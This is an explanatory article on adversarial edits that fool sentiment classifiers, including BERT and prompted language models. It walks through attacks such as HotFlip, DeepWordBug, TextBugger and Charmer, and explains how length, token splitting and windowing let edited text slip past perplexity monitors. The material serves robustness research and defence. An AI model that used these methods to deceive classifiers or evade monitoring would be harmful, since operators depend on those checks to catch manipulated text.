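# Character, word and sentence edits as attacks on sentiment classifiers, and why some escape perplexity monitors

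## Sentiment classifiers, text edits and the measures of an attack

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a text, usually as positive or negative. Companies use these classifiers to sort product reviews and customer messages. Researchers use them to study attacks on language software, partly because the task is simple and anyone can check the answer. An attack here means a small edit that makes the classifier choose the wrong label, such as swapping a letter, substituting a synonym, inserting "not", or translating the text into another language and back. Readers easily notice some of these edits but not others. One proposed defence is a perplexity monitor, which flags any text to which a language model gives a very low probability. It catches some kinds of edit far better than others.

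### How a classifier reads a text

A classifier computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. It can produce those scores in two ways. A fine-tuned classifier starts as a pretrained language model, such as Google's BERT (2018), which developers then train further on labelled examples of one task. After this training, a model that labels reviews can do no other task. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) attacked a BERT with 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

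A prompted model is a large language model that gets the task in words, with no further training. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024), one piece of instruction goes before the review and another after it, and the scores are the probabilities that the model gives to the label words as its next output. A more recent variant, the decision model, takes an instruction and a list of options and returns a choice instead of prose. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 configurations of such models on text.

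All of these models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "wonderful" is usually a single token. If it is misspelled as "wondreful", a human reader barely slows down, but the vocabulary has no entry for it, so the software splits it into fragments, perhaps "won", "dre" and "ful", none of which means praise. Older classifiers that worked on whole words fared worse, because changing a character amounted to replacing the word with a placeholder for "unknown", as Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Elephant in the Room*.

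### The reviews in the test sets

Studies of these attacks repeatedly use three collections of English reviews. SST-2, the one with short texts, comes from a treebank that Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) built for *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They took 11,855 sentences from film reviews, split them into 215,154 phrases, and had three paid judges rate every phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. The two-label version drops the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the data, and leaves 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 at 92.43%.

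IMDB (films) and Yelp (mostly restaurants and other local businesses) consist of whole reviews, which average 215 and 152 words by Jin and colleagues' count. The sentiment labels come from the reviewers' own ratings, not from annotators. On Yelp, one or two stars count as negative and four or five as positive, which leaves out three-star reviews. IMDB also omits middling ratings. The remaining reviews are therefore mostly emphatic, and a long emphatic review tends to make its point several times.

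The repetition in longer reviews ought to protect a classifier, since an attacker who changes one "awful" leaves the others intact. But Xu and colleagues found that two of the attacks they tested produced better-looking edits on longer Yelp reviews. They suspect that more words offer more weak spots to attack.

### One review, edited four ways

Most readers would call this eight-word review positive: "A slow film, but the acting is wonderful." The table shows how the main kinds of edit might change it. Edit distance, in the third column, is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original into the edited text.

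| Edit | Result | Edit distance | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character edit | A slow film, but the acting is wondreful. | 2 | positive |
| Word substitution | A slow film, but the acting is marvellous. | 8 | positive |
| Inserted negation | A slow film, but the acting is not wonderful. | 4 | negative |
| Back-translation | The film is slow, but the actors are wonderful. | well over 10 | positive |

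The edits change characters, words or sentence structure. Those that change sentence structure are called structural edits, and they include negation, back-translation and paraphrasing.

Each level has many variants. In their survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), Roth, Gao and colleagues describe typos that imitate hitting a neighbouring key, common misspellings such as "acheive", and look-alikes such as a lower-case L for a capital I, or "cl" for "d". Replacement words can come from a thesaurus, from a language model's guesses at a blanked-out word, or from an embedding space. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a text, and items used in similar ways get similar numbers. Because "fast" and "slow" appear in similar sentences, they can end up as neighbours in an embedding space, so an attack that picks replacements there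 may choose an antonym.

The negation row differs from the other three because the edit changes the correct label. The classifier is wrong if it still answers "positive" after the negation, whereas with the other edits it is wrong if its answer changes. A tester who overlooks this will record a correct response as a failure, so an attack counts as valid only if a human reader would give the edited text the label that the tester treats as correct.

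Negating a positive review usually makes it negative, but negating a negative review may leave it with no clear label. Socher and colleagues give the example of a film that "was not terrible", which means that it was better than terrible but not necessarily good.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker is in the best position in the white-box case, where they have the model's weights. They can use the weights to compute a gradient, which estimates how much changing each token would hurt the model's prediction. Roth and colleagues note that a single backward pass gives this estimate for every token. The estimate is rough because it treats the model as nearly linear around the text, which it isn't, but attacks that use it usually succeed.

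In the black-box case, the attacker doesn't have the classifier's weights and has to send it texts and observe the outputs. This is slow but not hard if the classifier returns its scores. TextFooler, the word-substitution attack of Jin and colleagues, deletes each word in turn, measures how far the score of the correct label drops, and starts its replacements with the word whose deletion caused the largest drop.

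Many services return only the label. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, regard this as the realistic setting, since most commercial interfaces give no confidence scores to show an attacker whether an edit is helping. Their attack swaps in random synonyms until the label flips, restores as many of the original words as it can while keeping the label wrong, and then samples other combinations of synonyms to find a less conspicuous version. Every query costs money, and a stream of near-identical reviews may expose the attacker even if each one looks natural.

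All of these are searched attacks, which query the classifier and keep the edits that worsen its predictions most. A fixed edit needs no feedback from the classifier under test. It may come from a simple rule, such as "swap two letters in the longest adjective", or from a search on a different model. Lan and colleagues searched for their text edits on a single decision model, Jev, and gave the same edits to the other models. A searched attack comes close to measuring the worst damage an attack can do to a classifier, whereas a fixed edit measures something nearer to the damage from ordinary bad luck or from an attacker with no access to the classifier.

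### Counting successes

Suppose a test set has $N$ texts, the classifier labels $C$ of them correctly before any edit, and the attack flips $F$ of those $C$. Then

- clean accuracy $= C/N$
- attack success rate (ASR) $= F/C$
- accuracy under attack $= (C-F)/N$, which equals clean accuracy × (1 − ASR).

If a classifier labels 920 of 1,000 reviews correctly and an attack flips 460 of those, clean accuracy is 92%, the attack success rate (ASR) is 50% and accuracy under attack is 46%. The ASR excludes the 80 reviews that the classifier already got wrong, since they need no attack. The ASR alone is therefore a poor measure of how useful the classifier still is. With the same ASR, a classifier with 60% clean accuracy would have 30% accuracy under attack.

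If a monitor flags 300 of the 460 successful attacks, the remaining 160, or 17.4% of the 920, both fool the classifier and escape the monitor. This is the figure that matters to an operator who blocks flagged texts, and it can rank attacks quite differently from the plain ASR. It should be reported with the false alarm rate, which is the share of unedited texts that the monitor flags, because a useless monitor that flagged everything would also bring the 17.4% down to zero.

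Published figures do not always follow these definitions, even under the same names. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) defines accuracy after the attack as the fraction of adversarial documents that still get their correct label, so the figure depends on whether those documents include texts the classifier already got wrong before the attack. *PivotAttack* (2026) leaves out inputs that a large language model refuses to answer. This is defensible, but a refusal still leaves the classifier's operator without a label for the review.

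An attack's measured success also depends on how the tries are counted. Lan and colleagues report both the share of texts for which at least one edited version fools the model and the share of all edited versions that fool it. If every review has five edited versions and exactly one works, the first rate is 100% and the second is 20%.

Checking whether edits preserve the sentiment can change the measured success rate even more. Lan and colleagues passed their edited texts to two other language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and counted an attack as label-consistent only if both recovered the original label without having seen it. On a pool of 50 SST-2 sentences, with the models choosing between options, the combined attacks fooled Jev on 93.9% of the sentences it first got right, but only 73.5% after the check. For another model, OpenJEV, the rate fell from 64.6% to 16.7%. A good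 part of the apparent success may therefore have come from edits that changed or blurred the sentiment. However, the checked rates could be too low, because an edit that also fools the checkers fails the check even if a person would read it without trouble.

### Why "imperceptible" fits text poorly

Papers on text attacks often describe their edits as "imperceptible", a term that comes from work on images. In the standard example, which Xu and colleagues retell, noise too faint to see makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon, though the picture still shows a panda. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can cap how much each number may change and lower the cap until nobody could notice the difference.

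The smallest possible edit to a text is one character, and even a small edit can reverse the meaning, as inserting "not" does. Xu and colleagues therefore require an adversarial text not only to fool the classifier and resemble the original, which is enough for images, but also to read fluently and keep its original label. They argue that only people can judge the last condition. Without it, attacks would be trivial, because replacing "amazing" with "awful" would count as one.

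A few text edits are nearly invisible to a human reader. A Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a" in most fonts, and some characters have no width. A program that inspects character codes finds both immediately. Whether an edit is stealthy therefore depends on who or what is checking the text, since a human reader can miss an edit that a monitor detects, or the reverse.

Human readers also don't normally have the original text for comparison. On a review site, "wondreful" looks like any other typo, and Roth and colleagues note that some attacks imitate human mistakes for this reason. The relevant measure there is whether the text makes readers suspicious, which has to be tested with people.

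### Stand-ins for visibility

Such experiments are slow and expensive, so most papers compute a measure instead. The simplest is edit distance. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' examples, "Hello" is at distance 1 from "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo", and at distance 2 from "Haloo". Swapping two neighbouring letters counts as 2 edits, since the definition doesn't include swaps. Edit distance doesn't account for meaning or appearance. In the table above, the sentence with the inserted "not" is closer to the original than the one with the harmless synonym, and replacing a letter with a look-alike adds as much distance as replacing it with an obviously different one.

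The share of words changed suits word substitutions better. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) computes it by comparing the original and edited texts position by position, which works as long as they have the same number of words. Inserting one word at the start may make every later position mismatch. The measure also ignores which word changed and depends heavily on text length. One word is 12.5% of the sample review but under 0.5% of an average IMDB review.

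The third measure tries to capture meaning. An encoder (a model that turns a text into an embedding) processes both versions, and the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings $u$ and $v$ gives the similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. Many papers use Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, but *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) uses all-mpnet-base-v2, and *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) uses T5. Similarity scores from different encoders are not directly comparable.

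Text length also affects similarity scores. When Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT, the average similarity was 0.86 on IMDB reviews and 0.65 on single film-review sentences of about 20 words. The attack changed more words per IMDB review despite the higher similarity, roughly 13 against 3. Those words were a smaller share of the text, 6.1% against 16.7%.

The most serious flaw of similarity as a measure is that it ignores polarity. A single adjective often decides a sentiment label, and *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) warns that swapping an adjective for its antonym could deceive a checker that relies on BERTScore, a related measure that compares two texts token by token. The paper concludes that neither BERTScore nor cosine similarity reflects the quality of an attack well.

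Some papers also evaluate an attack with the same measures that the attack uses to choose its edits. TextFooler rejects any replacement that pushes similarity below a threshold, and its evaluation then reports similarity. Guo and colleagues go further and guide their search with a weighted sum of similarity, share of words changed, grammatical errors and perplexity. An attack that optimises a measure will score well on it, whether or not a reader would agree with the score. Papers also differ in which attacks they include in their averages. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* averages over successful attacks only, as Xu and colleagues do for word overlap and fluency, because a failed attack that changed nothing would otherwise get a perfect score.

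The last stand-in is perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For each token, take the probability that the model gave it in view of the tokens before it. Take the logarithm of each probability, average the logarithms, reverse the sign, and raise $e$ to the result. For a text $x$ with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

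If the model gave every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. The value depends on the language model that computes it (Guo and colleagues use GPT-2, from 2019), so a threshold chosen for one model cannot simply be reused with another. Perplexity does not measure whether an edit preserved the label, since "the acting is dreadful" and "the acting is wonderful" are equally ordinary English. The other three measures compare the edited text with the original, which a monitor on a live service never has. Such a monitor can still compute perplexity, which requires only the text it receives.

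## How one edit changes a classifier's score and a text's perplexity

A classifier's scores and a monitor's perplexity both depend only on the text, but they are different functions of it, so an edit can change one a lot and the other very little. We can see much of this from the definitions, without running any attacks.

### Margin and surprise

The margin of a text $x$ is the score of its correct label $y$ minus the best score among the wrong labels:

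$$m(x)=s_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}s_j(x)$$

The classifier misclassifies a review when the margin falls below zero. If a review starts with a margin of 2, the attacker needs an edit that lowers it by more than 2.

The monitor computes a text's perplexity as $e^{T(x)/n}$, where $T(x)$ is the total surprise, the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the text's $n$ tokens.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. One extra nat makes a text about 2.7 times less probable, and 20 extra nats make it about 485 million times less probable.

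This example uses the review from the previous section, "A slow film, but the acting is wonderful", with an assumed margin of 2.0. The numbers in the table are invented. All four edits leave the review positive for a human reader.

| Edit | Change in margin | New margin | Change in total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" to "wondreful" | −2.6 | −0.6 | +20 nats |
| "acting" to "actnig" | −0.1 | 1.9 | +18 nats |
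| "wonderful" to "disarming" | −2.4 | −0.4 | +2 nats |
| "wonderful" to "marvellous" | −0.2 | 1.8 | +1 nat |

The two typos are almost equally improbable, but only "wondreful" fools the classifier. "Disarming" also fools it and is only a tenth as surprising. An attacker who expects a perplexity monitor would therefore choose "disarming", even though "wondreful" lowers the margin further. An attacker who rules out surprising edits has fewer to choose from, so the best remaining edit may be weaker than the best overall. How much weaker depends on the classifier and the text.

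The definitions allow all four cases, but only experiments can show what share of real attacks falls into each. A perplexity monitor would be a good defence if nearly every successful edit resembled "wondreful", but close to useless if most resembled "disarming".

It may seem that the two quantities must be linked when one language model computes both, as it could with a prompted model. Leave the instruction aside and write the probability of a review together with the label word that follows it:

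$$\log p(x,\text{positive})=\log p(x)+\log p(\text{positive}\mid x)$$

The same holds for "negative". Subtracting one line from the other cancels $\log p(x)$, so the comparison between the labels doesn't contain the probability of the review, which is all that the monitor uses. The two could still be correlated in practice. Odd spellings are rare in training data, so a classifier's scores may be less reliable on them, and a search for edits that fool the classifier might then favor strange text. This is a guess about how models learn, and it doesn't follow from the definitions.

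### How far one edit can move the margin

For some simple classifiers it is possible to calculate a ceiling. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, look for a number $G$ such that, for any two texts at edit distance $d(x,x')$,

$$|m(x)-m(x')|\le G\cdot d(x,x')$$

$G$ is a Lipschitz constant. Dividing the margin by $G$ and rounding down gives a number of character edits that cannot flip the classifier's label. With $G=1$ and a margin of 2.4, for example, no two edits can flip it.

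When Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher trained small classifiers on SST-2 in the ordinary way, clean accuracy was 86% to 89%, but $G$ was too large for them to certify any sentence against even one edit. It ranged from 129 to 2,850, depending on how they measured distances inside the network. Forcing $G$ down to 1 let them certify 7% to 11% of sentences, but clean accuracy fell to between 63% and 67%. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 56%.

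A $G$ of 129 is only an upper bound on how far one edit can move the margin, and the largest change a typo can cause may be smaller. The method covers convolutional networks that read one character at a time. BERT and today's large language models are transformers, for which no finite $G$ exists in general, and their tokenizers add a further complication. Most of the models that people attack therefore have no known limit on how far one edit can move the margin.

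The same experiments included a brute-force check, which ran the classifier on every possible one-character edit of each sentence. SST-2 sentences that passed averaged 109.5 characters, and those that failed averaged 93.2. The paper's explanation is that a single character probably changes the meaning less in a longer sentence. Xu and colleagues suspect that longer texts offer more weak spots, which would have the opposite effect, but both effects may be real.

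### Counting the possible edits

How many single-character edits does a sentence have? Abad Rocamora and colleagues count them by imagining an empty slot before the first character, after the last, and between each pair of neighbours. A sentence of $\ell$ characters then has $2\ell+1$ positions. Each position can take any character of the alphabet $\Gamma$, or nothing. Putting a character into an empty slot is an insertion, and putting nothing in place of a character is a deletion. This gives at most

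$$(|\Gamma|+1)(2\ell+1)$$

results. For a 100-character sentence and a 70-character alphabet, that is 71 × 201 = 14,271.

This count is slightly too high. It includes edits that change nothing, such as replacing a character with itself or leaving an empty slot empty. It also counts some texts twice, because inserting an "l" just before an existing "l" gives the same text as inserting it just after. Without these duplicates, at most 13,970 different edited texts remain: 6,900 replacements, 6,970 insertions and 100 deletions.

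A computer can check 14,000 short texts quickly, but with two edits the bound rises to about 208 million. The true number is roughly half that, since making the same two edits in either order usually gives the same text. At three edits the bound is about 3 trillion. *RS-Del* (2023) extends the argument to 128 edits. It uses $255^r$ as a loose lower limit on the number of inputs within $r$ edits, so checking them all would take more than $10^{308}$ queries.

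The count also depends on which edits the tester allows. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) allowed only replacements by a neighbouring key. Its example sentence, "you 've seen them a million times .", has 2,951 variants with up to three such typos. With one typo, no SST-2 sentence in that setup had more than 206 variants. When Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher allowed any character in any position, including insertions and deletions, the maximum was 33,742. So a classifier that is provably safe against neighbouring-key typos may have been checked against less than 1% of the typos possible under the broader rule.

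### Why a search finds what random edits miss

Suppose that 20 of the 14,271 edits flip the label of a review. A random edit then has a 0.14% chance of flipping it. Trying 100 random edits gives a 13% chance of finding at least one of the 20, about 500 gives a 50% chance, and trying all of them is certain to succeed.

If a tester puts one random typo in each of 1,000 reviews like this one, they would expect one or two errors and might call the classifier robust. An attacker who can search for a typo that works would flip all 1,000. The results differ because each review has thousands of harmless edits and only a handful that flip the label, and a random test rarely picks one of those.

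An attacker who can see the classifier's scores doesn't need to search exhaustively, because changes in the margin show which edits help. An edit that lowers the margin from 2.0 to 0.7 is useful even though the label hasn't changed. A greedy search finds the best single edit, keeps it, and then looks for the next. For three edits, this takes about 43,000 queries, compared with 3 trillion for an exhaustive search, but it can miss two edits that work only as a pair.

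Charmer, the character attack of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, reduces the number of queries by first trying a space in every position, then trying the full alphabet only in the 20 positions where the space did the most harm. For the 100-character sentence, that means 201 + 20 × 71 = 1,621 queries. On SST-2, choosing positions this way beat choosing the same number at random, for every number they tried, from 1 to 70. The random version still searched over characters, so a fully random typo would presumably do even worse.

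For one edit, the shortcut seems to miss little. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher ran both Charmer and the brute-force check on their small classifiers, across four datasets and three variants of the network. The accuracy under attack from the two methods never differed by more than 0.17 percentage points. It is less clear how much the shortcut misses with several edits, because nobody can run the full check at that scale. Huang and colleagues studied keyboard typos, which kept the number of cases small enough to check exhaustively. They reported that training a model on attacks found by search left weaknesses that the exhaustive check exposed, so surviving a search is weaker evidence of robustness than surviving every edit.

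### How length dilutes surprise

Perplexity is an average, so its response to an edit depends on the length of the text. Suppose an edit adds $\Delta$ nats of total surprise and leaves the number of tokens $n$ unchanged. Then

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x')=e^{(T(x)+\Delta)/n}=\mathrm{PPL}(x)\cdot e^{\Delta/n}$$

If an edit adds 20 nats to the total negative log-likelihood of a 10-token text with a perplexity of 40, it multiplies the perplexity by $e^{2}$, to about 296. In a 200-token text with the same starting perplexity, the same 20 nats multiply it by $e^{0.1}$, to about 44. A monitor with a threshold of 100 would therefore flag the short text and pass the long one. Pushing the long text over 100 would take about 183 nats, or more than nine such edits.

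The formula somewhat exaggerates how well a long review hides a typo. Perplexity also varies less among long texts, because unusually predictable and unpredictable tokens average out, so a monitor can use a tighter threshold for them. If each token's surprise varied independently with a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over 10 tokens would have a standard deviation of 0.95, and the edit's shift of 2 nats per token would be 2.1 standard deviations. Over 200 tokens, the standard deviation would be 0.21, and the shift of 0.1 nats would be about half of one. The edit would therefore be 4.5 times harder to detect, rather than 20 times. Real tokens aren't independent, and some reviewers write oddly throughout, which extra length doesn't average away, so the true factor is probably between 4.5 and 20.

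### Scoring short windows

One remedy is to measure perplexity over short chunks instead of the whole text. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) describes two filters. One compares the average surprise of the whole text with a threshold. The other cuts the text into chunks of 10 tokens and flags it if any chunk exceeds a threshold. If all 20 nats of the edit above fall into one chunk, that chunk's perplexity rises from 40 to 296, even in a 200-token review. *SCI-Defense* (2026) uses 10-token windows for this reason, with GPT-2 as the language model. It scores only the first 1,024 tokens, so it would miss an edit after that point.

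If windows don't overlap, an edit can straddle the boundary between two of them. When the 20 nats are split evenly between the two, each window reaches a perplexity of only about 109. Overlapping windows would fix this, but the monitor would have more windows to score.

More windows also mean more chances of a false alarm. If an ordinary window exceeds the threshold with probability $q$, and windows are independent, an unedited text with $w$ windows triggers the monitor with probability

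$$1-(1-q)^w$$

With $q=1\%$, a one-window text has a 1% false alarm rate, but a 200-token review with 20 windows has a rate of about 18%. To bring the review's rate back to 1%, the operator has to raise the threshold until only about one ordinary window in 2,000 exceeds it, which lets more attacks through.

Jain and colleagues measured false alarms on ordinary instructions to chat models, which are not reviews but show the size of the problem. Averaged over five language models, the whole-text filter wrongly flagged 6.29% of instructions and the windowed filter 8.87%. Switching from the whole-text to the windowed filter raised the rate from 5.71% to 16.15% with Guanaco but lowered it from 4.35% to 2.48% with ChatGLM. The rate could fall because each filter had its own threshold, set at the highest value found in another collection of unattacked prompts, so one could be stricter than the other.

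Some text has high perplexity even when nobody has tampered with it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) lists code, web addresses and mathematics as likely sources of false alarms, and *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) adds technical documentation, jargon and multilingual text. Film reviews contain little code, but a list of Hungarian cast members could easily fill a 10-token window. In the Gemini paper, windows of 20 tokens gave the best trade-off between detections and false alarms, but the paper warns that one setting may not suit every topic.

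### A misspelling also adds tokens

So far the number of tokens has stayed fixed, but a misspelling usually changes it. The sample review has 10 tokens if each word and punctuation mark, including the closing full stop, is one token. If "wonderful" is misspelled as "wondreful" and the tokenizer splits it into "won", "dre" and "ful", the review has 12.

At a perplexity of 40, the original's total surprise is 10 × ln 40, or 36.9 nats. If an edit adds 20 nats, the total rises to 56.9. Averaged over 10 tokens, that gives a perplexity of 296, but over 12 tokens it gives about 115. The two extra tokens cut the perplexity by more than half, even though the text is just as improbable.

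In fact, perplexity can even fall. If an edit adds $a$ tokens and $\Delta$ nats, perplexity rises only when

$$\frac{\Delta}{a}>\frac{T(x)}{n}$$

An edit that adds tokens raises perplexity only if the added surprise per added token exceeds the existing average, which here is 3.7 nats. A misspelling that added 2 tokens but only 5 nats would make the review about 148 times less probable, yet lower its perplexity from 40 to 33. This could happen if the first fragment of the misspelled word made the remaining ones easy to predict. A monitor that used total surprise would avoid this problem, but total surprise grows with length, so it would flag long reviews just for being long.

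The split also depends on the tokenizer. The classifier and the monitor's language model usually use different tokenizers, so a typo that breaks a word into many pieces for one model may break it into only two for the other.

### "Good", "bad" and "goodd"

Abad Rocamora and colleagues give a small example with real numbers, which they computed with GPT-2:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 |
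| This film is bad | 237.38 |
| This film is goodd | 1044.97 |

Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning and raises perplexity by a factor of 1.7, while changing it to "goodd" keeps the meaning and raises perplexity by a factor of 7.6. The paper concludes that perplexity is a poor measure of whether an attack is imperceptible. This criticism of the measure seems right, because a human reader would barely mind the typo but would certainly care whether a film was called good or bad.

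A perplexity monitor should not flag "This film is bad", because it is an ordinary review that the classifier should label negative. A review containing "goodd" might come from an attacker, but it might equally be a typing error, and the monitor gives the text the same score in either case.

The sentences are also very short, which magnifies the typo's effect on perplexity. If GPT-2 scored four tokens in the first sentence and five in the third, with the stray "d" as a token of its own, the typo added 5 × ln 1044.97 − 4 × ln 136.60, or about 15 nats, to the total negative log-likelihood. Adding the same 15 nats and one extra token to a 200-token review with a perplexity of 40 would raise its perplexity to about 42.

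## Attack experiments with character edits

Almost every character attack that searches for its edits follows the same loop. It ranks the words or positions of a text by how much they affect the score of the correct label, tries edits at the top of the ranking, keeps the most damaging one, and continues until the label flips or it reaches its edit limit. Published attacks differ mainly in how they rank, how many edits they try at each place, and whether they rank again after an edit.

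### HotFlip: ranking by gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that reads one character at a time, and assumed that the attacker has its weights. The classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the slot for that character. Replacing an "a" with a "b" moves the 1 from one slot to another. If $J$ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, the replacement at position $i$ changes it by roughly

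$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

One backward pass gives this estimate for every possible replacement. Insertions and deletions each count as a series of replacements, because an insertion shifts the rest of the word one place to the right and a deletion shifts it one place to the left.

To make several edits, HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the 10 most promising partly edited texts at each step and extends each of them. Making three edits to a 100-character text with a 70-character alphabet takes about 30 forward and 30 backward passes. Trying every replacement at every step would take about 210,000 forward passes.

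The character tests used news articles on four topics, not reviews. In one article about Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's label from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, the beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even counting only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence.

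Ebrahimi and colleagues also examined how a typo affects a character-level model by listing the words whose internal representations were closest to that of the edited word. The nearest neighbours of "pas!t" included "pasture" and "pasturing", and those of "loral" included "moral" and "coral". The original word was not among the five nearest in either case. A model that reads characters has no "unknown" category for misspellings, so it may confuse a misspelling with another word.

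They also tried word replacements on SST sentences, but allowed only close neighbours in the embedding space with the same part of speech. Under those limits, one or two replacements made the classifier mislabel 41 sentences, 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

### DeepWordBug: ranking words by their scores

Most attackers don't have the weights. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced DeepWordBug, which needs only the classifier's scores. Their example is "This is definitely my favorite restaurant". To find out how much "favorite" matters, the attack can do any of the following:

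- replace it with the placeholder for an unknown word and see how far the score falls
- compare the score of "This is definitely my favorite" with that of "This is definitely my"
- compare the score of "favorite restaurant" with that of "restaurant".

A fourth method adds the last two differences together. DeepWordBug then goes down the ranking and makes a random one-letter edit or swap in each word until it reaches its edit limit. It doesn't check whether a different typo would work better.

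The table gives accuracy on two-label reviews with a limit of 30 edits. For DeepWordBug, it gives the accuracy under whichever of the four ranking methods worked best.

| Classifier and reviews | No attack | Random places | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, Yelp | 95.9% | 95.4% | 34.5% |
| Word-level, Amazon | 95.5% | 93.9% | 36.2% |
| Character-level, Yelp | 95.3% | 91.2% | 42.8% |
| Character-level, Amazon | 95.2% | 93.4% | 46.4% |

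Thirty typos in well-chosen places lowered the classifiers' accuracy to below 50%, whereas the same number in random places had very little effect. However, 30 typos are not subtle. For the word-level classifier, each typo falls in a different word, so together they alter 23% of the words in an average Yelp review.

The kind of typo made little difference to the word-level classifier, which turned nearly every misspelling into the same "unknown" placeholder. Swaps were less effective attacks only because each one uses two edits. Enlarging the classifier's dictionary from 5,000 to 20,000 words didn't help it resist the attacks, presumably because the added words weren't misspellings.

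Common words have many real words one letter away, so a character edit can turn one into another. Gao and colleagues argue that a typo will rarely do this, because there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings and a dictionary has perhaps 50,000 words, but their argument wrongly treats a misspelling as a random string. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran older attacks on a different task, one of them deleted a letter from "likes" and got "lies", which changed the meaning of the sentence. HotFlip avoids most such cases by rejecting any edit that produces a word in the vocabulary.

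### TextBugger: several edits per word

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, added a comparison of edits at each word. The black-box version of their attack works as follows:

1. Score each sentence of the review on its own, and set aside those whose label differs from the label of the whole review.
2. Take the remaining sentences in order, starting with the one that the classifier is most confident about.
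3. Delete each word of the sentence in turn and rank the words by how far the score falls.
4. For the top word, make five versions: a space inside the word ("f oolish"), a missing letter ("folish"), two swapped letters ("fooilsh"), a look-alike or neighbouring key ("fo0lish"), and a similar word ("silly").
5. Keep the version that lowers the score of the correct label most, then go on to the next word.

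TextBugger succeeds when the label flips and fails if the cosine similarity between the edited and original reviews falls to 0.8 or below. The fifth version is a word substitution, so TextBugger isn't purely a character attack, although the search picked that version less often than most of the others.

If the attacker has access to the model's weights, the attack can use a gradient to rank the words. On IMDB reviews, this version had an ASR of 95.2% against logistic regression, 90.5% against a convolutional network and 86.7% against an LSTM, a network that reads words in sequence. It changed 4% to 7% of the words, whereas changing 10% of the words at random flipped fewer than 3% of reviews. One successful attack included changing "no" to "No", which can matter to a model that stores the two forms as separate words.

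### Charmer: ranking every position

DeepWordBug and TextBugger rank the words in a text once and use that ranking to choose which words to edit. Charmer, the attack of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, ranks character positions instead, and ranks them again after each edit. For each edit, it first tests a space in every position, or deletes the space if there already is one. It then tries the full alphabet and a deletion in the 20 positions where this did the most harm. It keeps the edited text with the lowest margin and stops if the label has flipped. Otherwise it repeats the process on the edited text, for up to 10 edits.

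Re-ranking helps because one edit can change which parts of the text matter to the classifier. In the SST-2 sentence "it 's a charming and often affecting journey", the classifier may rely on "charming" at first, and on "affecting" after an edit corrupts "charming".

An average SST-2 sentence has about 214 positions, and Charmer's alphabet for that dataset has 55 characters, so each edit requires about 1,334 queries. The attack took little more than a second per sentence on a research GPU. Against a paid service, the average attack would require sending about 2,000 nearly identical sentences. A faster version tries the full alphabet only at the most sensitive position, which reduces the number of queries to about 270 per edit.

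On SST-2, Charmer had a 100% attack success rate against a fine-tuned BERT, compared with 81.39% for DeepWordBug. Charmer needed 1.47 edits on average, and a single edit was enough for 64.02% of the sentences that BERT had labelled correctly.

The prompted model was Llama 2-Chat 7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters. Because each query to it took more computation, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the fast version and searched only inside tokens that masking had shown to be important. The ASR was 95.47%, with 2.55 edits on average. The fast version had needed only 1.74 edits against BERT, but the narrower search may explain some of the difference. Both models are now old and small, so a high ASR against them is poor evidence about current models.

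### Fragments and stray punctuation

Typos fooled the word-level models of 2018 by turning words into unknown tokens, but that doesn't explain why typos also fooled BERT. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found at least one unknown token in 28.99% of the SST-2 sentences attacked with TextBugger, which uses unusual look-alike characters, and in none of those attacked with Charmer or DeepWordBug.

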